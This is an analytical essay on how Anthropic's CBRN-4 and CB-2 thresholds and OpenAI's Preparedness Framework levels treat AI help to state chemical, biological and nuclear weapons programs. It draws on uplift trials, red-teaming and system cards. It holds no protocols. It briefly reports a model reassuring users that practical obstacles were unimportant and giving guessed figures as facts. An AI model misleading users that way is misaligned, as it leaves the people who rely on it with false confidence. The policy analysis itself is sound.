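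Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to cross the lower bound on all six computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on a new set of general computational biology problems. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests for ASL-4 were "largely saturated" and based its decision mainly on trials and red-teaming.

In one new trial, Anthropic recruited twenty molecular biologists with PhDs and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some could use a Claude model, while others had only the internet. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports. Anthropic had decided in advance to look for a significant difference between the groups, with at least some participants fully succeeding. Participants with a model scored about twice as high as those without one, but the graders did not broadly consider any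 plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though with so few participants it could easily have missed one.

Anthropic also repeated the virology trial, but now required an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures instead of fewer than 4.5. It also seems to have dropped the doubling criterion that Opus 4.5 nearly met. The change made no difference to the rule-out for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, but the new limit will be much harder for later models to reach. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and thought the lower number better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a written protocol into laboratory work. That is plausible if one critical failure is usually enough to ruin the attempt, and Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise the limits. Still, it should expect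 some suspicion for loosening a limit just after a model came close to it.

The scientists who used Opus 4.6 did worse in this trial than those who had used Opus 4.5, with an average score of 0.52 against 0.61, although Opus 4.6 was better on most of the automated tests. The Opus 4.6 group had three days and the earlier group had four, which may explain the difference. If it doesn't, either the automated tests are a poor guide to how much a model helps people or the trials are too noisy to rank models. Anthropic had published a score of 0.67 for Opus 4.5 in November and did not explain the revision.

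In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CBRN-4, because it "still produced critical errors" that made the protocols unworkable. Anthropic repeated that the rule-out was less clear than it would like and that it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about it.

For Sonnet 4.6, released later that month, Anthropic returned to two automated tests and argued that the model would help ASL-4 actors no more than Opus 4.6 did. The comparison is fair, since Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower on creative biology and crossed the lower bound on only three of the six computational tasks, while Opus 4.6 had crossed it on all of them. But because the argument relied on this comparison, Anthropic could be no more certain that Sonnet 4.6 was below the threshold than it was about Opus 4.6.

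In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his multi-part review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the formal tests were no longer very informative and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He was discussing the whole assessment, including the tests of automated AI research, and he thought other companies' systems were worse. He agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but doubted that the same process would reliably get the right answer for its successor. The criticism is a little harsh for CBRN-4, because Anthropic did run controlled trials, but the decision had come to depend on how much weight the company gave to a few small experiments and expert opinions.

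### From scientists to state programs

Anthropic drew conclusions about states from tests of how well a model answered questions, or how much it helped individual scientists over a few days. None of these tests involved a state weapons program, and it is hard to see how they could have.

The twenty molecular biologists in Anthropic's trial resemble the team in the appendix definition of CBRN-4, in which biologists with new PhDs approach the level of a world-class bioweapons team. Anthropic tested whether the model could raise strong researchers to the level of "world-class experts". But the system cards use the policy's headline wording, about uplift to state programs. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic added another version of the threshold, in which a model must raise a "second-tier" state bioweapons program to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. This supports the view that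 Anthropic pictured a state as both the recipient of the help and the standard for measuring it, though the company never put this wording into the policy.

Inferring a model's effect on state programs from tests with scientists is most convincing when the model is weak. If a model can't do analysis that a program's own scientists do routinely, and an expert who questions it learns almost nothing, it is unlikely to transform the program. This argument was sensible for Opus 4, even though only one expert had red-teamed it. Anthropic could no longer make the argument for Opus 4.6, which passed the routine tasks. It had only the weaker evidence that scientists who used the model for a few days still made serious mistakes on paper.

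A state program might gain much more from the same model than those scientists did. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 thirty attempts at each creative biology question and counted only the best one, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.81. Anthropic argued that the average was the more faithful measure because a hypothetical adversary "would not be able to verify" which answers were correct. That is a good argument about novices, but a government laboratory can test thirty ideas and keep the one that works, so the higher score may well be more relevant to CBRN-4. Similarly, a critical failure that ruins a novice's only attempt may delay an experienced team by a few weeks while it finds and corrects the error.

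Other features of the tests could make the models look more dangerous than they are. The control groups had only the internet, whereas a state program has senior colleagues, unpublished results and years of practice. A model that doubles the score of a scientist working alone might add very little to such a program. Anthropic also cautioned that success at writing a protocol "may correlate poorly" with success at carrying it out, and that it did not know how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model that the cards do not describe, so outside readers can't tell whether the tests overstate or understate the danger from states.

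The tests also barely covered one of the policy's three routes to CBRN-4, speeding up a program's existing processes. The creative biology questions and the red-teaming were mostly about novelty, and the virology trial was about a technical barrier. The bioinformatics and computational biology tasks are somewhat relevant to speed, but no test measured how much time a model would save an experienced team.

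Anthropic's evidence on speed was not very reassuring. The red-teamers generally agreed that Opus 4.6 was a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, and Anthropic concluded from the trial with molecular biologists that the model offered "meaningful acceleration" for research and brainstorming. In both cases Anthropic put most weight on the model's failure to produce new ideas, though it also mentioned quantitative risk modeling without giving details. That failure is a good reason to think the model can't design a novel weapon, but a government doesn't need new ideas to finish work on a known agent sooner. Faster reading and brainstorming may not speed up a weapons program substantially if most of the delays are in the laboratory, but Anthropic did not make this argument, and its published tests do not establish it.

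All the CBRN-4 tests were about biology, although the threshold's name also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests and drew instead on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, which shares only high-level results with the company to protect sensitive information. Anthropic does not publish those results. The secrecy is easy to justify, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's conclusion that its models fall below the threshold for the weapons that state programs have historically focused on most.

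Anthropic said one of the main reasons for its uncertainty was its limited understanding of the threat actors, the relevant capabilities and how those capabilities translate into real-world risk. It attributed this partly to restrictions on access to information. The missing information was about foreign weapons programs, so a government is more likely to have it, and more experiments with volunteers would not have provided it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, red-teamed both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the center worked with other government partners on Opus 4.6 and considered whether the model's ideas would be useful to biology experts "in a national security context". The cards describe what the center examined but do not give its findings separately.

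After Opus 4.5, and again after Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised to invest in better threat models and tests so it could judge CBRN-4 more precisely. It had little time to do so before version 3.0 of the policy, which set different weapons thresholds, took effect on February 24, 2026.

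## Anthropic's 2026 thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons

Since February 2026, Anthropic has replaced CBRN-4, its threshold for substantial help to state weapons programs, and then revised the replacement. Version 3.0 of its policy introduced a threshold for significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 changed the test to whether a model can replace a rare human specialist. Neither wording mentions states. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any model has crossed either threshold, though by June it was much less sure that none had.

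### Version 3.0 and unprecedented weapons

The main table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and still refers to novices, as earlier versions did. A model would reach CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it could "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has the same CB-2 wording, and the changelog lists no change to it in version 3.2, so the wording was in force for three months.

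Anthropic's example of a threat actor was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which is nearly the same as the wording in CBRN-4 but without the reference to states. A well-funded team of private biologists would therefore count, although the CBRN-4 headline left such teams out. A government laboratory would still count too, because the phrase was only an example. The new row thus covered a wider range of actors than the old threshold, and it removed the 2025 policy's mismatch between a headline about states and a definition about teams of junior scientists.

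Most of the other changes made the threshold narrower. CBRN-4 had no minimum level of harm, while the new threshold requires a weapon far worse than COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Such a weapon would be unlike anything in history. Anthropic had last used a death toll in the millions to mark a tier in 2023, in its early guess about ASL-4. The requirement also means that the word "chemical" in the row has almost no effect, because chemical agents do not spread from person to person and it is hard to imagine one doing more damage than a pandemic.

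The new row also gave much more weight to novelty. Under CBRN-4, designing a novel weapon was one of three examples of substantial uplift. A government laboratory that used a model to finish work on a long-known agent sooner would meet the CBRN-4 headline, but it would not fit a row titled "Novel chemical/biological weapons production". The text below that title did not repeat the word "novel", so a known agent capable of more harm than COVID-19 might have counted, though few readers would have expected it to. The laboratory would not fit CB-1 either, because its staff are not novices. The filters Anthropic uses against novices would probably still block some of the laboratory's questions.

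Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both rows. A model that gave substantial help to a state's nuclear program would have met the CBRN-4 headline in January 2026, but by March it would not have met any weapons threshold.

Anthropic's changelog gives no reason for removing states or two of the four kinds of weapon. The entry for version 3.0 calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement, where Anthropic gave its aims as reinforcing what had worked, improving the policy where necessary, and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. These general aims do not explain either removal. Anthropic wrote in the policy itself that it wanted to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and would deal with differing legal requirements in separate documents. This may explain the shorter list of weapons, but it is not obvious why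 help to a nuclear program should be a lower priority.

### State programs in the February Risk Report

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The first, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), identifies the actors CB-2 is meant to cover more clearly than the policy does. Anthropic wrote that it was focusing on the threat of novel weapons "from moderately well-resourced programs". It noted that international agreements prohibit such programs, but said there was "credible evidence" of secret ones, citing a US State Department report on compliance with arms control treaties. Those treaties bind governments, so Anthropic was evidently still thinking mainly of states. It planned to consider smaller groups and individuals if models became capable enough to make the threat plausible.

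Anthropic also explained why novel weapons needed a separate category, which it had never done for CBRN-4. The harm could be greater, the weapons and their uses are much more uncertain, and the people who would try to make them are "for now" likely to be more sophisticated. A catastrophe would require a well-resourced program to attempt an unprecedented weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It still made the threat a priority because the damage could be enormous, defenses are hard to build, and rare disasters come with little warning.

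This is a better argument for a higher tier than anything in the 2025 policy, but it is mostly about the weapon rather than who makes it, so it applies equally to a private group that could make something worse than COVID-19. It gives no particular reason to worry about a government that uses a model to make a known weapon sooner, a case the row in version 3.0 did not cover.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, did not meet the threshold. Much of the evidence came from the model's system card, including the trials in which scientists with PhDs still made serious mistakes. The Risk Report gives an average of 5.6 critical failures in the virology trial, while the system card gives 6.6. Both figures are far above the limit of 1.8.

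The automated tests were less reassuring. Opus 4.6 scored far above people with PhDs on the creative biology questions, where they scored 0.14, and it exceeded the upper bound on three of the six computational biology tasks. In the trial on novel biological workflows, some plans worried some of the experts, though none worried all of them.

Anthropic wrote in its summary that Opus 4.6 could not provide uplift to well-resourced actors seeking to produce novel weapons, but in the detailed section it wrote only that the model could not provide "substantial and catastrophically consequential" uplift. The evidence supports only the narrower claim, since the expert red-teamers generally agreed that the model made research faster and broader.

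Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with "substantial uncertainty". It rated the report's other three categories, including known weapons, "very low" or "very low but not negligible". Anthropic said it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of which kinds of help would matter most. It also said it had removed some training data to make the model less dangerous, and that a sophisticated actor with the weights might be able to reverse this through further training. If so, the scores could understate what a state would get from a stolen copy.

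### The substitution test

Version 3.3 redefined CB-2 when it took effect on May 26, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new definition. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm.

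Anthropic compares the model to a world-leading specialist. The model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team that could not make such a weapon without recruiting a specialist of that calibre could succeed by using the model instead. The team must be able to complete the whole task, from designing the agent and checking that it works to formulating and disseminating it, though Anthropic includes each stage only "as relevant".

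Four footnotes make the comparison more specific. The team might be a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities. Anthropic says it is interested in teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". There are few such specialists in the world, for example "hundreds". "Would otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons of particular concern are those that could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

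| | CBRN-4 headline (March 2025) | CB-2 in version 3.0 (February 2026) | CB-2 in version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | A moderately resourced state program with expert teams | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced expert-backed team | A well-resourced team, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Amount of help | Substantial uplift | Significant help | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
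| Task | Development | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Everything from design to dissemination, as relevant |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Minimum harm | None | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Probably the world in 2023 | None in the row | The best AI models of 2023 |

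Some changes in version 3.3 loosened the thresholds and others tightened them. A threshold is looser if a model must be more capable to reach it, and tighter if a less capable model is enough.

Anthropic tightened the threshold most clearly by lowering the level of harm. A model that could replace the specialist needed for a weapon as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. The 2023 baseline also tightens it, because Anthropic can't clear a new model on the grounds that last year's was nearly as helpful. The number of specialists matters too. If only five people in the world had the relevant expertise, a model would have to match one of those five, whereas with several hundred it only has to match the least expert.

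The change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" makes the threshold much harder to reach. A model can save experts months of work, suggest promising ideas and fill gaps in their knowledge without being able to replace any of them. The requirement to complete the whole task makes the threshold harder still to reach, since a model might replace the specialist at the design stage but be of little use later.

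The effect of changing "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" is harder to judge, because Anthropic never specified how much money the "moderately resourced" team in version 3.0 had. A program with millions of dollars is not very rich by government standards, so the two terms may well describe the same kind of team. If the "well-resourced" team is richer, the change would tighten the threshold, because a richer team needs less help from a model.

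Together, these changes probably loosened the threshold. The lower level of harm matters only for a model that can already replace a specialist, and only if it is good enough for one kind of weapon but not for a worse kind. The stricter requirement about help matters for every model that is useful to experts but falls short of them. Models seem likely to fit the second description for much longer than the first, and Anthropic's tests suggest that current models fit it now.

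The comparison with the 2025 policy is more mixed. The test in that policy's appendix was whether a model could bring junior biologists close to the level of a world-class state team. The substitution test still concerns recent PhDs, but the standard is now what they could do with one outstanding recruit. Becoming comparable to an entire world-class team seems harder, so someone who took the appendix as the real definition of CBRN-4 could reasonably see version 3.3 as stricter. Version 3.3 also covers chemical weapons, which the appendix did not. Like the appendix, it has no time limit.

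The more advanced a government's program is, the less likely the rewritten threshold is to cover it, because the program is less likely to lack the expertise that the threshold is about. Suppose a government already employs several of the world's leading specialists, and a model halves the time they need to design a new agent. This could have been significant help to a threat actor under version 3.0, but it doesn't count under version 3.3 because the government didn't need to recruit anyone. The program in the footnote could belong to a government, but probably one that is just starting a program or has trouble attracting talent.

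### Reasons and timing

Anthropic wrote in the changelog and on its page of policy updates that version 3.3 revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The phrase suggests that the earlier wording covered the wrong models, but does not indicate whether it covered too many or too few.

Anthropic published the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14. According to its table of contents, the section on the updated threshold takes up less than a page. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, according to the document, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

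The February report suggests a sensible motive for the change. In it, Anthropic complained that the threat was inherently difficult to connect to tests of a model's capabilities, and worried that blocking every relevant use could have "serious costs to society" by slowing useful biology. Almost any good research assistant helps a team of experts somewhat. If "significantly help" covered a model that merely summarizes papers well, knowing that a model met the threshold would tell us little about its danger. Whether a model can do what only a few hundred people can do is a more definite question, even if nobody can answer it precisely.

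But the timing is a reason for suspicion. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic changed the threshold two days before it released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The card for Claude Mythos 5 followed shortly after, in June. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

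That sentence is very close to the threshold Anthropic had abandoned a few weeks earlier. Under version 3.0, the company could still have argued that Mythos 5 did not help with weapons far worse than COVID-19, or that it helped with development but not deployment, but it could hardly have argued that the model gave no significant help. Rewriting the threshold therefore made it much easier to conclude that Mythos 5 was below it, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

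Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only substitution for scarce expertise "to the exclusion of other methods". He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but risky to rely on alone. More generally, he expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a crossing is imminent.

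He also expects companies to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it obviously poses the danger the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos 5, adding expanded safeguards that restrict access to advanced biology without declaring that the model had reached CB-2. Anthropic also had less reason to avoid such a declaration than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not establish adequate protections before the next level. Under version 3.4, crossing a threshold mainly calls for protections that Anthropic had already largely chosen to apply.

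### Claude models under the substitution test

Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same model with different safeguards, so they share the underlying capabilities that Anthropic compares with the threshold. Anyone can use Fable, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The August Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15. According to a Benzinga story on Webull, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. The rating for novel weapons had therefore not changed since February, although the models had improved a great deal. The rating for known weapons had risen from "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the report, but according to The Next Web it had not done so.

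Anthropic's most detailed evidence is in the September 1 system card for Mythos 5.1. The company asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it provides rare and crucial insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median score was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert.

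These ratings are good evidence that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold as Anthropic now defines it, since only a rating of 4 resembles substitution. But that conclusion depends heavily on the definition, because most people would say an assistant gives significant help if it saves an expert meaningful time or is as good as a knowledgeable specialist.

In another exercise, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group tested substitution more directly with a defensive task. Five biologists with PhD-level training each worked with an expert on language models for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team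 beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Anthropic agreed with the consultancy that the generalists had "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario, with specialists keeping a modest advantage in noticing technical details. That is close to what the threshold describes. But only five teams took part, and the specialists may not have been among the few hundred best in the world. Every team also had the model, so the exercise does not establish that the model closed the gap. The generalists might have done nearly as well as the specialists without it, although seven of the nine participants who gave a view rated the task impossible without the model.

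Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. The model rarely produced novel ideas, tended to converge on the same design however people asked, and showed poor strategic judgment. It reassured users that practical obstacles were unimportant until someone challenged it. It also made errors of scale and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans.

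This is a strong argument against substitution, because the model has not replaced a specialist if the team still needs one to notice its errors. A well-funded program could discover some of the errors by experiment, but that would take time and would not make up for a lack of good ideas. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they had to rely on their own expertise to get useful answers.

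The card also includes two automated tests for CB-2, both about predicting or designing the function of biological sequences. In one, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the US market for machine learning in biology. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision from the public evidence, still emphasized that the decision depended on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are probably the best way to study substitution, but they are slow and expensive and have small samples.

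Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, did not cross the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from its system card. Teams again had 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" like those of earlier models.

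If the graders are right, the model did about three weeks' work in two days. That speedup would have been relevant to CBRN-4, but Anthropic has no reason to count it under the substitution test. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its mind. He also doubted that its methods would identify the decisive model in advance. He has a point, because if nobody has decided what would be sufficient, Anthropic could keep judging modest improvements insufficient for a long time.

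### Where states remain

Anthropic still publicly expresses concern about state weapons programs. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and wrote that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate them. It also wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else.

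Anthropic's explanation for initially blocking almost all biology questions to Fable 5 would have fitted CBRN-4 well, but it fits the current threshold poorly, because a model can speed up a state program without replacing any scarce specialist. Anthropic's safeguards therefore seem to reflect a broader concern than its policy does.

The policy itself mentions states in the row on automated research, where Anthropic's recommendations also cover users backed by "top-tier states". This row applies to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic lists "weapons development" as one of these fields, along with energy, robotics and AI.

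The row covers more than chemical and biological weapons, so help to a nuclear program fits there better than anywhere else in the policy. It also includes the concern about geopolitical advantage that Amodei had raised in 2024. But it is a weak substitute for CBRN-4, because a model that cut two years off a moderately resourced program's work would probably fall short of automating the research of a large, top-tier team.

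Anthropic also does not currently test for the part about weapons. It says its evaluations will focus on AI research "for now", because models are likely to be good at it, it is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other threats. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. A model that transformed a government's weapons research without doing either would fit the row's general description but not meet Anthropic's criteria for it.

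There is a little evidence about who has tried to misuse Claude for biology. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse as one of seven categories. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A WDBO news story calls the people behind the biology cases "unnamed actors" and mentions state-sponsored groups in connection with propaganda.

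The word "scientists" suggests that Anthropic is right to plan for users with more training than the novice in CB-1. But the word applies equally to people employed by a government program, a university or a private laboratory.

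## OpenAI's Critical level for biological and chemical capability

OpenAI has never set a threshold for models that help state weapons programs. Critical, the top level of its Preparedness Framework, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could make an agent from start to finish without human help. A model that speeds up a government's work on a familiar agent would usually fit neither description. In November 2026 OpenAI placed its newest models at Critical for cybersecurity but at High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry.

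### The four levels of the 2023 beta

In December 2023 OpenAI sorted CBRN help into four levels. A model at Low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A model at Medium gave existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model reached High if it could enable an expert to develop a new threat, or enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, to create a threat of any kind. It reached Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enable anyone to create a known one, or complete the whole engineering or production cycle through connected equipment with no human involved.

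OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was High or lower. OpenAI called these risk levels speculative and expected to refine them.

For known threats, OpenAI ranked help to experts below help to novices. A model's capability counted as Medium if it helped an expert make a weapon, High if it helped a first-year student make the same weapon, and Critical if it helped anyone who asked.

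This order reflects OpenAI's main concern about known threats, which was how many people could make a weapon. It wrote that help for experts "increases the accessibility" of creating a threat, that help for people with basic training was a "major increase in accessibility", and that help for anyone would "maximally extend" it. Helping a state weapons program ranks low on this scale, however dangerous the program is, because such help adds hardly anyone to the number of people who can make a weapon.

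For new threats, OpenAI instead ranked a model's help by the severity of the threat. It put help with even a weak new threat at High, because a model that could produce one might soon produce a catastrophic one, and because vaccines and other defenses against new threats are much weaker or don't exist. It reserved Critical for help with a new threat comparable to what it calls a Class A agent of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), meaning one that has high mortality and spreads easily. Such an agent could kill millions of people.

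OpenAI thought the risk at Medium was limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". Governments have expertise too. The mention of reputation presumably means that experts could lose their careers if caught. That may deter a university biologist but not a scientist whose employer wants the weapon, a difference OpenAI did not discuss.

Anthropic later chose the opposite order, placing state programs one level above novices. The two companies may still have agreed about the facts. A few missing details might give an expert the "meaningfully improved assistance" that OpenAI's Medium required, whereas CBRN-4 required substantial uplift to a whole program. A model could well supply those details before it could help a novice, and transform a state program only much later. But OpenAI had no higher level for the larger kind of help. A model that took two years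 off a government's work on a known agent would have stayed at Medium, the same level as one that saved a few hours, unless it also helped novices or produced something new.

The beta mentions states as users only under cybersecurity. A model reached Medium in that category if it greatly increased the productivity of skilled operators, for example by saving them more than half their time on important tasks. OpenAI noted that this included "low-level (potentially state) actors" using known methods, and gave Russian disinformation groups as an example, but it made no such comment about weapons programs.

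OpenAI planned to test experts as well as students. The Preparedness Framework (Beta) includes a template scorecard, with placeholders for the results, in which professionals with doctorates and undergraduates with some relevant coursework do the same written task. Some participants use only a search engine and others also use a model, and graders compare the accuracy, completeness and innovation of their answers. This design could have shown whether a model helped experts more than students, which a test with only novices can't show.

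### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, has only two levels. A model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, again with a new CDC Class A agent as the example. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

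| Kind of help | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| An expert creates a known threat | Medium | No level |
| Someone with basic training creates a known threat | High | High |
| Anyone at all creates a known threat | Critical | High |
| An expert develops a weak new threat | High | No level |
| An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |
| A model completes the full cycle without human intervention | Critical, for all CBRN threats | Critical, for biological threats only |
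| Help with nuclear or radiological weapons | Same levels as other weapons | No level |

OpenAI said in the change log that it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is fair, because under the beta nothing happened when a model moved from Low to Medium. But Medium was the only level that covered experts working on known threats, so removing it left no level for the kind of help most state programs would probably want.

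The change log does not list three other changes separately. OpenAI removed the clause that placed a model at High if it enabled an expert to create a weak new threat, and the one that placed a model at Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. It also limited the clause about models working without humans to biology. Version 2's distinction between existing routes to harm (High) and new ones (Critical) partly explains these changes. An untrained person who makes a known weapon is using an existing route, so that case belongs at High.

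That distinction explains the treatment of weak new threats less well. They fall outside High, which mentions only known threats, and are not dangerous enough for Critical. OpenAI may have reasoned that a weak agent would not cause severe harm, which it now defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But in 2023 it had included weak new threats as a warning of worse ones to come, and it did not say why it no longer needed that warning.

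The removals also made Critical harder to reach. Under the beta, if a model could guide a complete beginner to a known weapon, OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until suitable safeguards were in place. Under version 2, OpenAI needs only suitable security during development and safeguards before release.

Chemical weapons still count toward both levels, but OpenAI tests for them indirectly. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This approach would miss a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology. That gap matters for state programs because several governments have built and used chemical weapons.

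### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability to a new list of research categories, which it studies but does not track against capability levels. If it finds a worrying nuclear or radiological capability, it plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

OpenAI said that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive classified knowledge, fissile material and specialized equipment. It concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building these weapons, and tests whether they do.

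These are good reasons to worry less about novices. They are weaker for governments, which can buy or build the equipment and may already have the material and some of the secrets. A model might be able to provide what a government still lacks, such as faster engineering work. The argument about classified information is stronger, because a company can't write a good test for knowledge it isn't allowed to have.

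OpenAI's description of the nuclear category fits a state program better than any other part of its framework, but the category has no threshold. It covers a model that could "enable or significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Speeding up existing work was one of Anthropic's three examples of help to a state under CBRN-4, and remaining undetected matters to a country hiding a program from inspectors.

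### Whether "expert" includes a government

Version 2 sets out the risk behind each level. For High, the risk is more frequent biological or chemical "terror events by non-state actors" using known kinds of threat. The definitions of the biological and chemical levels mention states only in the phrase "non-state actors", which excludes them, and OpenAI does not explain why.

At the Critical level, OpenAI is worried about "proliferating the ability" to create a new threat as severe as a Class A agent, which could kill millions of people and against which society would have few defenses. The statement does not name an actor, so it could cover a government that gains the ability. But the word "proliferating" suggests that OpenAI was thinking about the ability spreading to more people, rather than about improvements to a program that already has it.

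The framework defines "novice" but not "expert". Government programs employ experts, so a model that enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent would meet the Critical wording even if that expert worked for a state. In that sense Critical covers state programs, but incompletely, for a few reasons.

The most important condition is that the agent has to be new. Faster work on a long-known agent does not meet the Critical level unless the model does the entire job without people. The word "enable" may also exclude faster work on new agents, because it suggests that the expert could not have succeeded without the model. A program that would have developed a new agent in six years and now does it in two has gained a great deal, but the model arguably did not enable it to develop the agent.

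The threshold also refers to "an expert", in the singular. If a model can enable one scientist to develop a new agent, it can surely do the same for a government with hundreds of them. But a model might provide the last thing a large, well-equipped program needs and still be far too weak to enable a single scientist to succeed. OpenAI does not specify whether the expert has a laboratory and staff, so it is unclear whether such a model would meet the threshold.

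OpenAI's general criteria don't explain the lack of a threshold for states either. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

- The risk is plausible, so OpenAI can describe how frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe, by the framework's definition.
- It is net new, so nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
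- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it.

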